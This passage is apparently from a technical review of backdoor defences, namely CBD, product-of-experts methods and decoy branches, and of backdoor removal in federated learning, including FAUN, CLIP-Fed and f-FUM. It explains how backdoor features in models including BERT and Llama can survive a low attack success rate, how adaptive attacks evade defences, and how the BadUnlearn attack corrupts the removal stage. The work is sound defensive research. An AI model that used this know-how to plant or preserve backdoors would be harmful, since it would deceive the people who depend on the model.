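A preservation loss on film reviews protects the model's ability to classify film reviews, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether LLaMA and Qwen could still answer questions, write summaries or follow instructions after the defence.

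## Can the attack's internal features be separated, and not only its outputs?

A defended model can stop giving the attacker's answer and still detect the trigger. Three training-time defences try to prevent this by having a second network learn the backdoor and keeping the main model from learning it. All three greatly reduce the attack success rate (ASR) in their developers' tests, but the evidence about what remains inside the main model is much weaker.

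### The same feature with a different answer

A classifier's last layer multiplies features by weights to get the logits. Suppose the sentiment classifier has a feature that equals 1 when a review contains "cf" and 0 otherwise. In the backdoored model, this feature adds 8 to the margin, which is the "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit. The other words in a negative review give a margin of −3, and those in a positive review give +3. The table shows what happens if training changes only the weight on the trigger feature. The numbers are invented, and the last column uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p)$ for the negative review.

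| Weight on trigger feature | Triggered negative review: probability of "positive" | Triggered positive review: probability of "positive" | Divergence from backdoored model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| +8 (backdoored) | 99.3% | 99.998% | 0 |
| 0 | 4.7% | 95.3% | 3.0 |
| −8 | 0.002% | 0.7% | 10.9 |

Both changes stop the attack on the negative review, but the model still computes the trigger feature in every row. With a weight of 0, the model answers correctly, but an attacker who can train it further needs to restore only one weight. With a weight of −8, the trigger still controls the output and now makes the model label positive reviews negative. The divergence loss favours this model because its predictions are furthest from the reference's.

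### Testing whether the feature is gone

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect from a model's internal features whether an input contains the trigger. If it succeeds, the features still carry that information. But a probe might also succeed on a model that was never poisoned, since any image network can represent a bright patch in a corner, so the result is informative only when compared with the result on an unpoisoned model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe may evade it.

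Another test is to fine-tune the defended model on a few poisoned examples and measure how quickly the ASR rises. If the backdoor features are gone, the model should relearn the backdoor about as slowly as a model that never had it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) uses this kind of retraining to look for backdoor features that survive despite a low ASR.

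*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a test of how easily a backdoor returns in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text. After two existing defences, as few as 50 poisoned examples restored a high attack success rate (ASR). The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the model's weights associated with the backdoor. This slower rise is better evidence of internal change than a low ASR alone.

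Testers can also look for other inputs that activate the same features. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that patterns visibly different from the training trigger can activate the same backdoor. Defences that neutralise the original trigger often leave these alternatives working.

### Measuring shared information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $R$ is a feature of a backdoored network and $Z$ is a feature of the main model, their mutual information is

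$$I(Z;R) = H(R) - H(R \mid Z), \qquad H(R) = -\sum_r p(r)\log p(r).$$

$H(R)$ is the entropy of $R$, a measure of how uncertain its value is, and $H(R \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. Mutual information is zero when $R$ and $Z$ are independent. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) points out that it covers nonlinear as well as linear relationships.

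Suppose 10% of the inputs contain a trigger, and $R$ is 1 for those inputs and 0 for the rest. The mutual information between $Z$ and $R$ is 0.325 nats whether $Z$ always equals $R$ or is always its opposite, because in both cases $Z$ reveals exactly which inputs contain the trigger. A mutual-information penalty on features would penalize both cases equally, whereas a divergence loss on outputs can reward a model for reversing its answer.

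Mutual information is itself a KL divergence:

$$I(Z;R) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z,R)\,\|\,p(Z)\,p(R)\big).$$

This divergence compares how often values of $Z$ and $R$ occur together with how often they would if the two were independent. Training minimises it, and it cannot fall below zero, whereas an objective that maximises the divergence between two models' predictions may have no upper limit.

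### CBD: a second network that avoids the first one's features

CBD, an early-stopping defence from *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), applies this penalty between two networks. It trains the first network on the poisoned data for about five epochs, so that the network learns the backdoor but little of the real task, and then freezes it. CBD then trains the main model from scratch on the same data for 100 epochs.

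If $X$ is the image, $Y$ its label, and $Z$ and $R$ the features just before the last layer in the main model and the frozen network, CBD aims to minimise

$$\beta\, I(Z;X) - I(Z;Y) + I(Z;R).$$

The first term discourages the main model from storing unnecessary detail about the image, the second rewards it for keeping information about the label, and the third penalises information it shares with the backdoored network. These quantities are hard to calculate for a large network, so CBD replaces each with a substitute it can train on.

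1. For $I(Z;X)$, it penalises the squared length of the feature vector. The derivation starts from an upper bound for features with random noise and then sets the noise to zero. At that point the bound is infinite, so the remaining term is best understood as an ordinary penalty on large features.
2. For $I(Z;Y)$, it uses cross-entropy on the labels, with a separate weight for each example.
3. For $I(Z;R)$, it trains a third network, called a discriminator. The discriminator receives pairs of feature vectors and learns to distinguish pairs from the same image from pairs that CBD has shuffled between images. The main model learns to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable.

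The discriminator's objective is

$$\min_{M}\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(z,r)}[D(z,r)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(z)p(r)}[D(z,r)],$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's score. This gives a training signal for dependence, but it doesn't calculate the mutual information itself. A discriminator that is too weak can miss a relationship, so a low value doesn't prove that the features are independent.

The weight on each example's cross-entropy comes from the losses of both networks:

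$$w(x) = \frac{\ell_R(x)}{\ell_R(x)+\ell_M(x)}.$$

If the backdoored network has a loss of 0.01 on a poisoned image and the main model has a loss of 2, the image gets a weight of about 0.005, so the main model barely learns from the false label. A clean image with losses of 1.5 and 0.5, respectively, gets a weight of 0.75.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and four on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows averages before and after the defence.

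| Dataset | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.65 → 1.60% | 85.14 → 87.00% |
| GTSRB | 99.69 → 1.82% | 96.33 → 95.17% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.61 → 0.91% | 85.74 → 87.90% |

The CIFAR-10 network scored 89.14% when trained normally on clean data, so CBD recovered only part of the accuracy lost to poisoning. CBD was less effective against WaNet, leaving an ASR of 4.24% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the briefly trained network learns this trigger less easily. With half of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, CBD still reduced WaNet's ASR to 8.75%.

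They also tested an attacker who adds faint noise to the poisoned images so that the first network doesn't learn the backdoor in time. The attack succeeded 99.62% of the time without a defence but only 4.31% of the time with CBD, probably because the noise worked less well on a newly initialised network.

CBD did much worse in a later comparison by Zhu and colleagues. They tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, a larger network, and the average ASR after the defense was 34.73%. The ASR was 2.13% for BadNets but 79.71% for WaNet. Some of the attacks were newer than CBD, and Zhu and colleagues, who developed a rival defense, may not have found CBD's best settings. Even so, CBD's original results don't seem to carry over reliably to other networks and attacks.

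The evidence about CBD's features comes from t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional features in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours close together. In a BadNets test, poisoned images formed their own cluster in the backdoored network but lay near images of their true classes in the main model. This suggests the trigger no longer dominated the main model's features. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide a weak trigger signal that a probe would find.

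Another plot shows the two networks' features in separate regions, but this is weaker evidence because two networks can encode the same information in different ways. The low ASR doesn't show that the features were separated either. The example weights alone could have kept the main model from learning the false labels, even if the mutual-information penalty didn't work.

Full independence may be undesirable because the first network learns some of the real task in its five epochs, and the main model needs some of the same information to classify images correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first network can learn useful features and that the penalty can remove them from the main model.

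### Product-of-experts defences

A product-of-experts defence trains the main model together with a weaker model and combines their predictions, so that the main model gains little by learning what the weaker one has already learned. It has no explicit penalty on shared features. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach in Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), a defence for text classifiers.

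DPoE's weaker model consists of only the first few layers of the language model. It should learn a simple trigger easily but struggle with the full task. If it gives probabilities $b$ and the main model gives $p$, the combined prediction is

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \beta \log b),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weaker model's influence. Both models train on the cross-entropy of $\hat p$, and only the main model remains in use afterwards.

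The effect is clearest in the gradient for the main model's logits, $\hat p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y]$. Suppose the main model gives each of four news classes 25% and $\beta = 1$. In ordinary training, the gradient for the labelled class is −0.75. If the article contains a trigger and the weaker model gives the attacker's label 97%, the combined prediction is also 97%, and the gradient shrinks to −0.03. If the weaker model also gives each class 25%, as it might for a difficult clean article, the gradient stays at −0.75.

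With this objective, the remaining gradient still points towards the false label but is 25 times smaller. Unlike a divergence loss, the objective doesn't push the main model away from the attacker's answer, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing another wrong class.

DPoE adds a method for handling false labels, which is the "denoised" part of its name. Liu and colleagues tried four such methods, including R-Drop, which passes each example through the main model twice with dropout and trains it to make the two predictions agree. The table averages results over four attacks on BERT, whose triggers are a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure, and a mixture of the three.

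| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, model trained on clean data | ASR, product of experts alone | ASR, with R-Drop | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with R-Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SST-2 | 97.6% | 19.7% | 21.4% | 13.6% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| OffensEval | 99.3% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| AG's News | 99.9% | 2.2% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 94.4% | 92.7% |

OffensEval is a set of posts labelled offensive or not. An attack success rate of 13.6% on SST-2 is lower than that of a model with no backdoor.

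On AG's News, sentence-structure triggers still had an ASR of 11.3% with R-Drop, about twice the clean model's 5.2%. Training the model towards less certain labels instead reduced the ASR to 0.05%, but clean accuracy fell to 90.1%. No method was best in every test.

DPoE also worked on the language model Llama-2-7B. With DPoE, the average attack success rate on SST-2 was 14.6%, and clean accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 95.6% without a defence.

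All of this evidence is about outputs. Liu and colleagues also plotted the models' confidence on poisoned examples, and found that the weaker model was very confident in the attacker's label while the main model was not. The main model starts from a language model without the backdoor, so it may never have learned to connect the trigger to the label. But its low confidence in that label doesn't show that the trigger has no other effect on the main model's features.

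### A decoy branch beside the main network

Zhu and colleagues designed their decoy method, Trapping and Removing (TR), for image networks trained from scratch. They argue that such training is harder to defend than fine-tuning a clean language model, because the network learns the real task and the backdoor at the same time. In their plots, poisoned images mix with clean ones when training starts from random weights, but are mostly separate when it starts from a pre-trained network.

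The decoy branch runs from the image to the same final classifier as the main network. For ResNet-18, the decoy has three small blocks, each with a mechanism that concentrates on the most informative regions of the image. Without additional losses, the decoy learned the backdoor faster than the main network in the first few epochs, but the main network would eventually learn it too.

The final prediction during training is a weighted average of the two branches' predictions, $P_o$ for the main network and $P_h$ for the decoy. The weights depend on each prediction's entropy $E$:

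$$w_o = \frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)}, \qquad w_h = 1-w_o.$$

The less certain branch gets more weight. If the decoy has already learned an easy clean image, the main network can therefore still learn it. But this also exposes the main network to poisoned images, so TR needs additional losses to keep the branches apart. With $S_o$ and $S_h$ as their features, the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}} + \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_g + \mathcal{L}_h.$$

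- $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the cross-entropy of the combined prediction. TR uses it alone for the first epoch.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{feat}} = \mathbb{E}[\cos(S_o(x),S_h(x))]$ makes the two branches' features point in different directions.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} = -\mathbb{E}\|P_o(x)-P_h(x)\|_2$ rewards different predictions.
- $\mathcal{L}_g = \mathbb{E}[\cos(S_o(x),c_h^y)+\cos(S_h(x),c_o^y)]$ pushes each branch away from the other's average features for the labelled class, $c^y$, from the previous epoch.
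- $\mathcal{L}_h = -\mathbb{E}[\cos(S_h(x),c_h^y)]$ keeps the decoy close to its own previous features, so that it holds on to the backdoor.

All four additional losses are bounded, because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1 and the distance between two probability distributions can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$. TR therefore avoids the unbounded growth of some KL objectives. It also needs no clean data.

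The table gives averages over the attacks in each test, before and after TR. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer trained on clean data before the attack.

| Data and network | Attacks | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.54 → 0.44% | 94.50 → 93.44% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5 | 96.18 → 0.01% | 75.22 → 74.36% |
| GTSRB, WRN-16-1 | 7 | 91.29 → 0.07% | 96.90 → 96.14% |
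| ImageNet-1k, ViT-B/16 | 1 | 97.27 → 0.08% | 81.55 → 81.79% |

TR took 27% longer than normal training on CIFAR-10, while CBD took about twice as long as normal. On clean CIFAR-10 data, TR lowered the smaller WRN-16-1 network's accuracy from 91.19% to 90.37%.

The size of the decoy can matter a great deal. With WRN-16-1 on CIFAR-10, WaNet's attack success rate was 1.33% with a two-block decoy, but 81.71% with one block and 80.41% with three. Zhu and colleagues recommend matching the decoy to the main network and adjusting it for new attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't measure its success rate to guide that adjustment.

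### Different features can give the same answer

Zhu and colleagues also removed some of the losses to see which were necessary. These results are attack success rates (ASRs) for WRN-16-1 on CIFAR-10. The two middle rows include $\mathcal{L}_g$ and $\mathcal{L}_h$. The dynamic attack uses a different trigger for each image, and SIG is a clean-label attack.

| Additional losses | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | SIG |
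|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99.91% | 98.46% | 92.92% | 85.86% | 76.80% |
| Features, without predictions | 96.84% | 97.72% | 92.04% | 83.24% | 75.82% |
| Predictions, without features | 0.00% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 65.13% | 73.37% |
| All four | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.33% | 1.06% | 0.00% |

Separating the features without separating the predictions failed against every attack. To see how this can happen, suppose the main network's features for a triggered image are $(1,0)$ and the decoy's are $(0,1)$, so their cosine similarity is zero. A classifier that gives the target class a weight of 5 on both features will still assign it the same high logit in each case. Pointing features in different directions therefore doesn't remove the information they carry, which mutual information is meant to measure.

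Separating predictions was enough for BadNets and Blend, whose triggers are fixed and simple. The other three attacks needed the feature loss as well. This shows that the feature loss helps change behaviour on difficult triggers, but the main network may still detect them.

### Adaptive attacks on the decoy

Zhu and colleagues tested three attackers who know about TR and add faint noise to the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The attackers know the network's design but can't interfere with its training.

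| Aim of the noise | Network | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the model uncertain about poisoned images | ResNet-18 | 99.99 → 0.00% | 88.23 → 94.49% |
| Stop the decoy from learning them | ResNet-18 | 99.84 → 0.01% | 81.04 → 94.16% |
| Make their features resemble those of clean images | WRN-16-1 | 80.84 → 1.90% | 75.58 → 90.03% |

The third attack is the most relevant to feature separation. It left the most backdoor behaviour in the main network, but TR still reduced its ASR to 1.90%.

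Clean accuracy rises from 75.58% to 90.03%, probably because TR trains a new network for 200 epochs, not because it repairs a damaged one. The lower figure appears to come from the attacker's own model, which trained for only 10 epochs while also optimising the noise.

The same difference makes the fall in ASR harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues explain that the noise transfers poorly to a network trained without the attacker's objective. If so, the attack might also have weakened in an ordinary new network with no defence. Training such a network on the same poisoned images would show how much of the improvement came from TR, but the reported results don't include this comparison.

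### What the main network does with a triggered image

One of Zhu and colleagues' examples suggests that TR can change the main network's prediction without making the network ignore the trigger. For a training image poisoned by a BadNets attack with target class 0, the decoy gave class 0 a probability above 99.99%. The main network gave an even higher probability to class 8, which was also wrong.

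Zhu and colleagues report that the main network often settles on arbitrary wrong classes for poisoned images. This happens because TR's prediction loss rewards the main network for disagreeing with the decoy, whichever class it predicts. A network that had never learned to respond to a small patch would usually predict the image's true class. The main network might have memorised individual training images instead of detecting the trigger, so recovered accuracy on new triggered images, which Zhu and colleagues don't report, would be a better test.

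The decoy's behaviour also complicates the claim that it traps the backdoor. During training, it gradually starts labelling every image as the target class, with or without a trigger. Its ASR is 100% and its clean accuracy is about 10% on ten classes, but a model that ignored its input and always predicted the target class would get the same scores. These scores therefore don't show that the knowledge of the trigger is in the decoy and absent from the main network.

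CBD gives more direct evidence of feature separation, because poisoned images moved towards their true classes in the main model's features. However, this is shown only in a plot for one attack. TR reduces ASR more consistently, but its results, like DPoE's, mainly show changed behaviour. A tester could look for feature separation by comparing each defended network with one trained only on clean data, applying the same probe to both and trying to reteach both the attack with the same number of poisoned examples.

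## Does it work for the global model in federated learning?

Apparently, no one has published a test in which a defender trains a new attack reference on flagged malicious inputs and then maximises the global model's KL divergence from it. The closest method is *f-FUM* (Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026), in which clients train the global model to diverge from a frozen copy of its compromised version. This removed most of the backdoor in small simulations, but the clients that hold the poisoned data have to carry out the removal.

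### Who can hold the flagged set?

The divergence loss needs inputs that contain the trigger, but a federated server receives only model updates. Server-side defences therefore usually flag clients instead of inputs. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a common approach in which the server compares each update with an aggregated or trusted model and treats large deviations as suspicious.

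A flagged client's model could serve as the attack reference, since it probably contains the backdoor. *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (Xu et al., 2025) describes one way to find such models. The server applies unlearning to each submitted model separately and filters out those that respond abnormally. This requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.

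Even with the right reference model, the server lacks triggered inputs. Training the global model to disagree with a backdoored model on clean inputs would mostly push it away from correct answers.

If nobody has tampered with an honest client's data, everything the client flags is a false alarm. It can contribute real poisoned examples only if an attacker has corrupted its data without its knowledge, for instance by planting images online that the client later collects. The table lists the options.

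| Who flags inputs | Source of the inputs | Possible attack reference | What the defender must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Proxy data it has collected or generated | Frozen global model or a flagged client's model | That the proxy data contain something close to the trigger |
| Honest clients | Their own training data | Frozen global model or a new model trained on flagged inputs | That some of them hold poisoned data and their detectors can find it |
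| Malicious clients | The data they poisoned | Frozen global model or a new model trained on flagged inputs | That the attackers run the defence as instructed |

### Sending the server a generator instead of data

In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) try to give the server suspicious inputs without sending it any client's data. Their method is different from Kurmanji and colleagues' SCRUB, despite the similar name.

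Each client runs two detectors on every class in its data. One flags examples whose features lie unusually far along the main direction of variation. The other splits the features into two clusters and flags the smaller one. The client then trains a generator, a small network that turns random noise into images resembling the flagged ones, and sends it to the server with its ordinary update. The server averages the generators' weights. Once federated training has finished, it uses the averaged generator to produce suspicious images $x_g$ and minimises

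$$3\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(M(x_g), u)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(M(x), y)\big],$$

where $u$ gives every class the same probability. This objective has no attack reference, and its uniform target doesn't help the model recover the true class.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB with up to 40% malicious clients, the method reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to as low as 3.88%, with clean accuracy above 91%. The server needs some clean, labelled examples for the second term, but not many.

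The clustering detector always returns a smaller cluster, whether or not the class contains poison. Every honest client therefore flags some clean images and trains its generator on them. The server averages the generators with equal weight, so when most clients are honest, most of the average comes from generators trained on unusual clean images. The low ASR suggests that the generated images were still close enough to the triggered ones to be useful in these tests.

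Wehbi and colleagues' assumption about attackers is harder to accept. They assume that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, and can't influence which examples the detectors flag. A client that controls its own software could instead train the generator on clean images and send that. The method is better suited to honest clients with poisoned data than to the attackers in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work, who choose what they send to the server.

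### Diverging from the frozen global model

Karimian and colleagues, including Kurmanji, adapt SCRUB to federated learning. Every client uses the compromised global model as a frozen reference. As in SCRUB, training alternates between diverging from the reference on the forget set and repairing the model on the retained data, then continues on the retained data alone. The clients train on their own devices, and the server averages their results after each phase, giving more weight to clients with more examples.

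The method allows different measures of divergence on the forget set. All of them have the form

$$D_f(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_k r_k\, f\!\left(\frac{p_k}{r_k}\right),$$

where $p$ and $r$ are again the predictions of the main model and the reference, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r)$, the direction with an upper limit. Karimian and colleagues also tested the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the chi-squared divergence,

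$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,r) = \sum_k \frac{(p_k-r_k)^2}{r_k}.$$

The main model starts as an exact copy of the reference, where all three divergences have zero gradient. Expanding them around that point shows how strongly each one pushes once the models differ slightly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2(p\,\|\,r), \qquad D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,r) \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\chi^2(p\,\|\,r).$$

With equal weights in the loss, Jensen–Shannon therefore begins with a quarter of the push of KL, and chi-squared with twice the push.

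The differences are larger far from the reference. For the football article with $r=(0.98, 0.015, 0.005)$, the chi-squared divergence is about 66 if the main model is certain of sport, the true class, and 199 if it is certain of business, so the wrong answer gets about three times the reward of the right one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost the same for both answers.

The most informative experiments used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, and a small patch as the trigger. In two of them, the forget set was one malicious client's entire dataset. One of these had five clients, with 66% of the malicious client's data corrupted, and the other had ten, with 80% corrupted. In a third experiment, five clients each forgot 10% of their data. The table compares KL and Jensen–Shannon with NoT, a rival method that negates weights. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

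| Data to forget | Before removal | KL | Jensen–Shannon | NoT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One client of 5 | 47.90% / 72.05% | 50.10% / 5.80% | 50.22% / 7.98% | 44.40% / 0.59% |
| One client of 10 | 48.21% / 77.24% | 49.44% / 2.16% | 49.06% / 1.04% | 46.18% / 0.38% |
| 10% at each of 5 clients | 45.16% / 81.07% | 51.03% / 0.34% | 50.35% / 0.68% | 38.58% / 34.30% |

Both divergences removed most of the attack. Clean accuracy rose, probably because the clients kept training on their retained data. The main comparisons don't include that extra training alone, so they don't show how much of the fall in ASR came from the divergence loss.

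Karimian and colleagues warn that a low ASR doesn't prove the model has forgotten the poison, since a damaged model may rarely predict the target class for any input. A model guessing at random among 100 classes would have an ASR of 1%. They therefore compare methods on the other datasets by clean accuracy alone. On CIFAR-10, removing one client of five raised clean accuracy from 52.22% to 69.62% with KL and to 77.50% with Jensen–Shannon. These figures suggest the choice of divergence matters, but they don't show whether the backdoor is gone. The main tables also omit recovered accuracy.

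The forget set was known in advance, so the experiments didn't test a detector. When the method removed a whole client, the forget set also included that client's clean examples, which made up a third of its data in the five-client case. ASR was higher with whole-client removal than when the clients forgot selected examples, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

A larger obstacle is that the clients with the poisoned data must take part. In the single-client tests, the client that planted the backdoor has to train its model to diverge from the reference. A real attacker could instead return the model unchanged or strengthen the backdoor, and the procedure gives the server no way to force it to cooperate. The procedure does make sense for a willing client, such as a hospital that discovers tampered records in its data and wants to remove their effect.

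### Separating features on the clients

Clients could also use an attack reference earlier, during ordinary local training. In one design, each client trains both of CBD's networks. The auxiliary network learns the backdoor from the local data, and the local model learns different features. The client sends only the local model's update to the server.

A contrastive loss can do the separating. Let $z$ be the local model's features for an image, $z^+$ its features for a slightly altered copy of the same image, and $r_j$ the auxiliary network's features for image $j$. The loss is

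$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau)+\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z,r_j)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Minimising it makes $z$ similar to $z^+$ and dissimilar to the auxiliary network's features. The loss is bounded for a fixed number of images. But it compares the directions of features instead of maximising KL divergence between predictions, so it has the same weakness as the feature loss in Zhu and colleagues' decoy method.

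This design helps privacy because the server doesn't need to inspect individual updates. However, it protects the global model from malicious clients only if those clients run it, and they have no reason to. A simulation that runs the defence on its "malicious" clients is testing honest clients with poisoned data, so its ASR is weak evidence of protection against attackers who can switch the defence off.

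Running the defence only on clients with clean data would not help either. Their auxiliary networks would have no backdoor to learn, so they would learn the easiest parts of the real task instead. The contrastive loss would then push the local models away from useful features, and the attackers' updates would still reach the server.

### Bad teachers and wrong labels

*Federated Learning with Extremely Noisy Clients via Negative Distillation* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses flagged clients' models as negative examples, but to deal with wrong labels rather than backdoors. Some clients' data has so many wrong labels, more than 90% in extreme cases, that their updates harm the global model. Lu and colleagues found that giving these clients as little weight as possible worked better than more elaborate weighting schemes. Their method, FedNed, still tries to make some use of them.

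FedNed first identifies the noisy clients and has each of them train two models. One learns from the client's own labels and serves as a "bad teacher" for negative distillation, in which the global model should avoid the teacher's incorrect knowledge. The other learns from pseudo-labels, which are the global model's predictions for the client's data. The server includes the second model in the average if it no longer looks noisy.

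A bad teacher trained on mostly wrong labels is much easier to use than a backdoored one. It makes mistakes on ordinary images, so disagreeing with it there usually moves the global model away from a wrong answer. Disagreeing with a backdoored model on ordinary images would mostly do harm, because it classifies most of them correctly.

The pseudo-labels would also fail against a backdoor already in the global model, because that model would give triggered images the attacker's label.

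Noisy clients are also more likely to cooperate. A client with carelessly labelled images has no reason to sabotage the bad teacher, but an attacker could submit a teacher that misbehaves only on inputs the server will never see. FedNed's results therefore support using bad models as negative examples, but not extending this approach to deliberate backdoors.

### Subtracting malicious updates from the weights

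Once the server knows which clients are malicious, it can work on their stored updates and avoid the need for triggered inputs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, call their version FAUN. For each malicious client $i$, the server averages the last ten updates to get $\bar g^i$. It then uses a small clean dataset to find a limited change $\delta^i$ that makes the update as harmful as possible, and averages $\bar g^i+\delta^i$ over the malicious clients. With $\bar g^*$ for the result, the removal rule is

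$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathcal{A}(\text{honest updates}) - \lambda_t\,\bar g^*.$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the server's usual way of combining updates. The weight $\lambda_t$ is 1 for the first few rounds (ten by default) and 0 afterwards, when the honest clients continue training without the removal term.

The table compares FAUN with retraining from scratch without the malicious clients. Each cell gives ASR and then clean accuracy.

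| Dataset | Before removal | FAUN | Retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.8% / 97.8% | 0.5% / 97.3% | 0.3% / 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2% / 83.9% | 1.3% / 84.4% | 0.2% / 84.5% |
| AG's News | 44.2% / 88.6% | 2.7% / 90.2% | 0.7% / 90.3% |

On MNIST, with 6 malicious clients out of 20, FAUN took 50 rounds and 124 seconds, while retraining took 200 rounds and 406 seconds. Two rounds of removal brought the ASR below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%.

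FAUN's published equations don't quite match the explanation that it cancels the attackers' influence. They define an update as a gradient, which ordinary training subtracts from the weights. Undoing a malicious update would mean adding it back, but the removal rule subtracts it again. The extra change $\delta^i$ also raises the loss on clean data after the subtraction. Taken literally, the rule damages the model, and the honest clients then have to repair it. The results may still hold, but the reason for them is less clear than in the published explanation.

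FAUN doesn't need the attackers' help, which makes it more realistic than divergence on the clients. But the server must have identified the attackers correctly, stored their individual updates and collected some clean data. These tests assume perfect identification. If the server flagged an honest client by mistake, FAUN would treat that client's useful updates as part of the attack.

### Pulling the global model towards CLIP

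A server can also train the global model to imitate a good reference model. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* describes CLIP-Fed, which combines a filter that removes suspicious clients with training on the server. The filter groups the submitted models by similarity and keeps a cluster containing at least half of them, on the assumption that most clients are honest.

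For the second part, the server needs images but has no access to the clients' data. It generates them with a multimodal language model, using prompts that vary the background and how much of the object is visible. It also adds noise in the range of image frequencies that small patches affect most, as a rough substitute for unknown triggers. The global model then learns from the correct labels and from CLIP:

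$$\mathrm{CE}(M(x), y) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{CLIP}(x)\,\|\,M(x)\big).$$

A separate contrastive loss aligns the global model's features with CLIP's.

The next table shows results for BadNets with 100 clients. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR. FLAME is an earlier defence that also clusters clients but adds noise to the global model instead of using a teacher. CIFAR-10-LT is a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes.

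| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.87% / 96.11% | 70.75% / 3.55% | 81.50% / 2.77% |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 70.88% / 80.17% | 69.13% / 5.16% | 73.07% / 4.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.06% / 97.12% | 45.09% / 38.02% | 45.47% / 0.39% |

On CIFAR-10, FLAME already removed nearly all of the backdoor, so CLIP-Fed mainly improved clean accuracy, by almost 11 points. On CIFAR-100, CLIP-Fed also removed far more of the attack than FLAME did. Leaving out the KL step on CIFAR-10 raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 2.62% to 7.37% and lowered clean accuracy from 81.43% to 75.08%, so imitation helped both to remove the backdoor and to preserve accuracy. With 40% malicious clients on CIFAR-10-LT, CLIP-Fed's ASR was still only 4.93%.

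CLIP-Fed avoids the two main obstacles to using the divergence loss, because it needs neither real triggered inputs nor help from the attackers. It is limited by its teacher, CLIP, which works well on the everyday objects in these datasets but may work poorly on specialised data such as medical scans.

### Attacking the removal stage

Removing a backdoor from a federated model often requires new updates from clients, which gives attackers another opportunity. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called BadUnlearn that exploits this. Some malicious clients behave normally during the original training, so the server doesn't remove them with the other attackers. During recovery, they send updates that keep the new model close to the poisoned one.

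The attackers aim to minimise

$$\big\|w^{\#} - \mathcal{A}(g_1,\ldots,g_n)\big\|,$$

where $w^{\#}$ is the poisoned model from the first stage and $g_1,\ldots,g_n$ are the clients' updates during recovery. This is hard to solve directly for some ways of combining updates, so each attacker sends a slightly changed version of $w^{\#}$ and adjusts the size of the change to get as close as possible.

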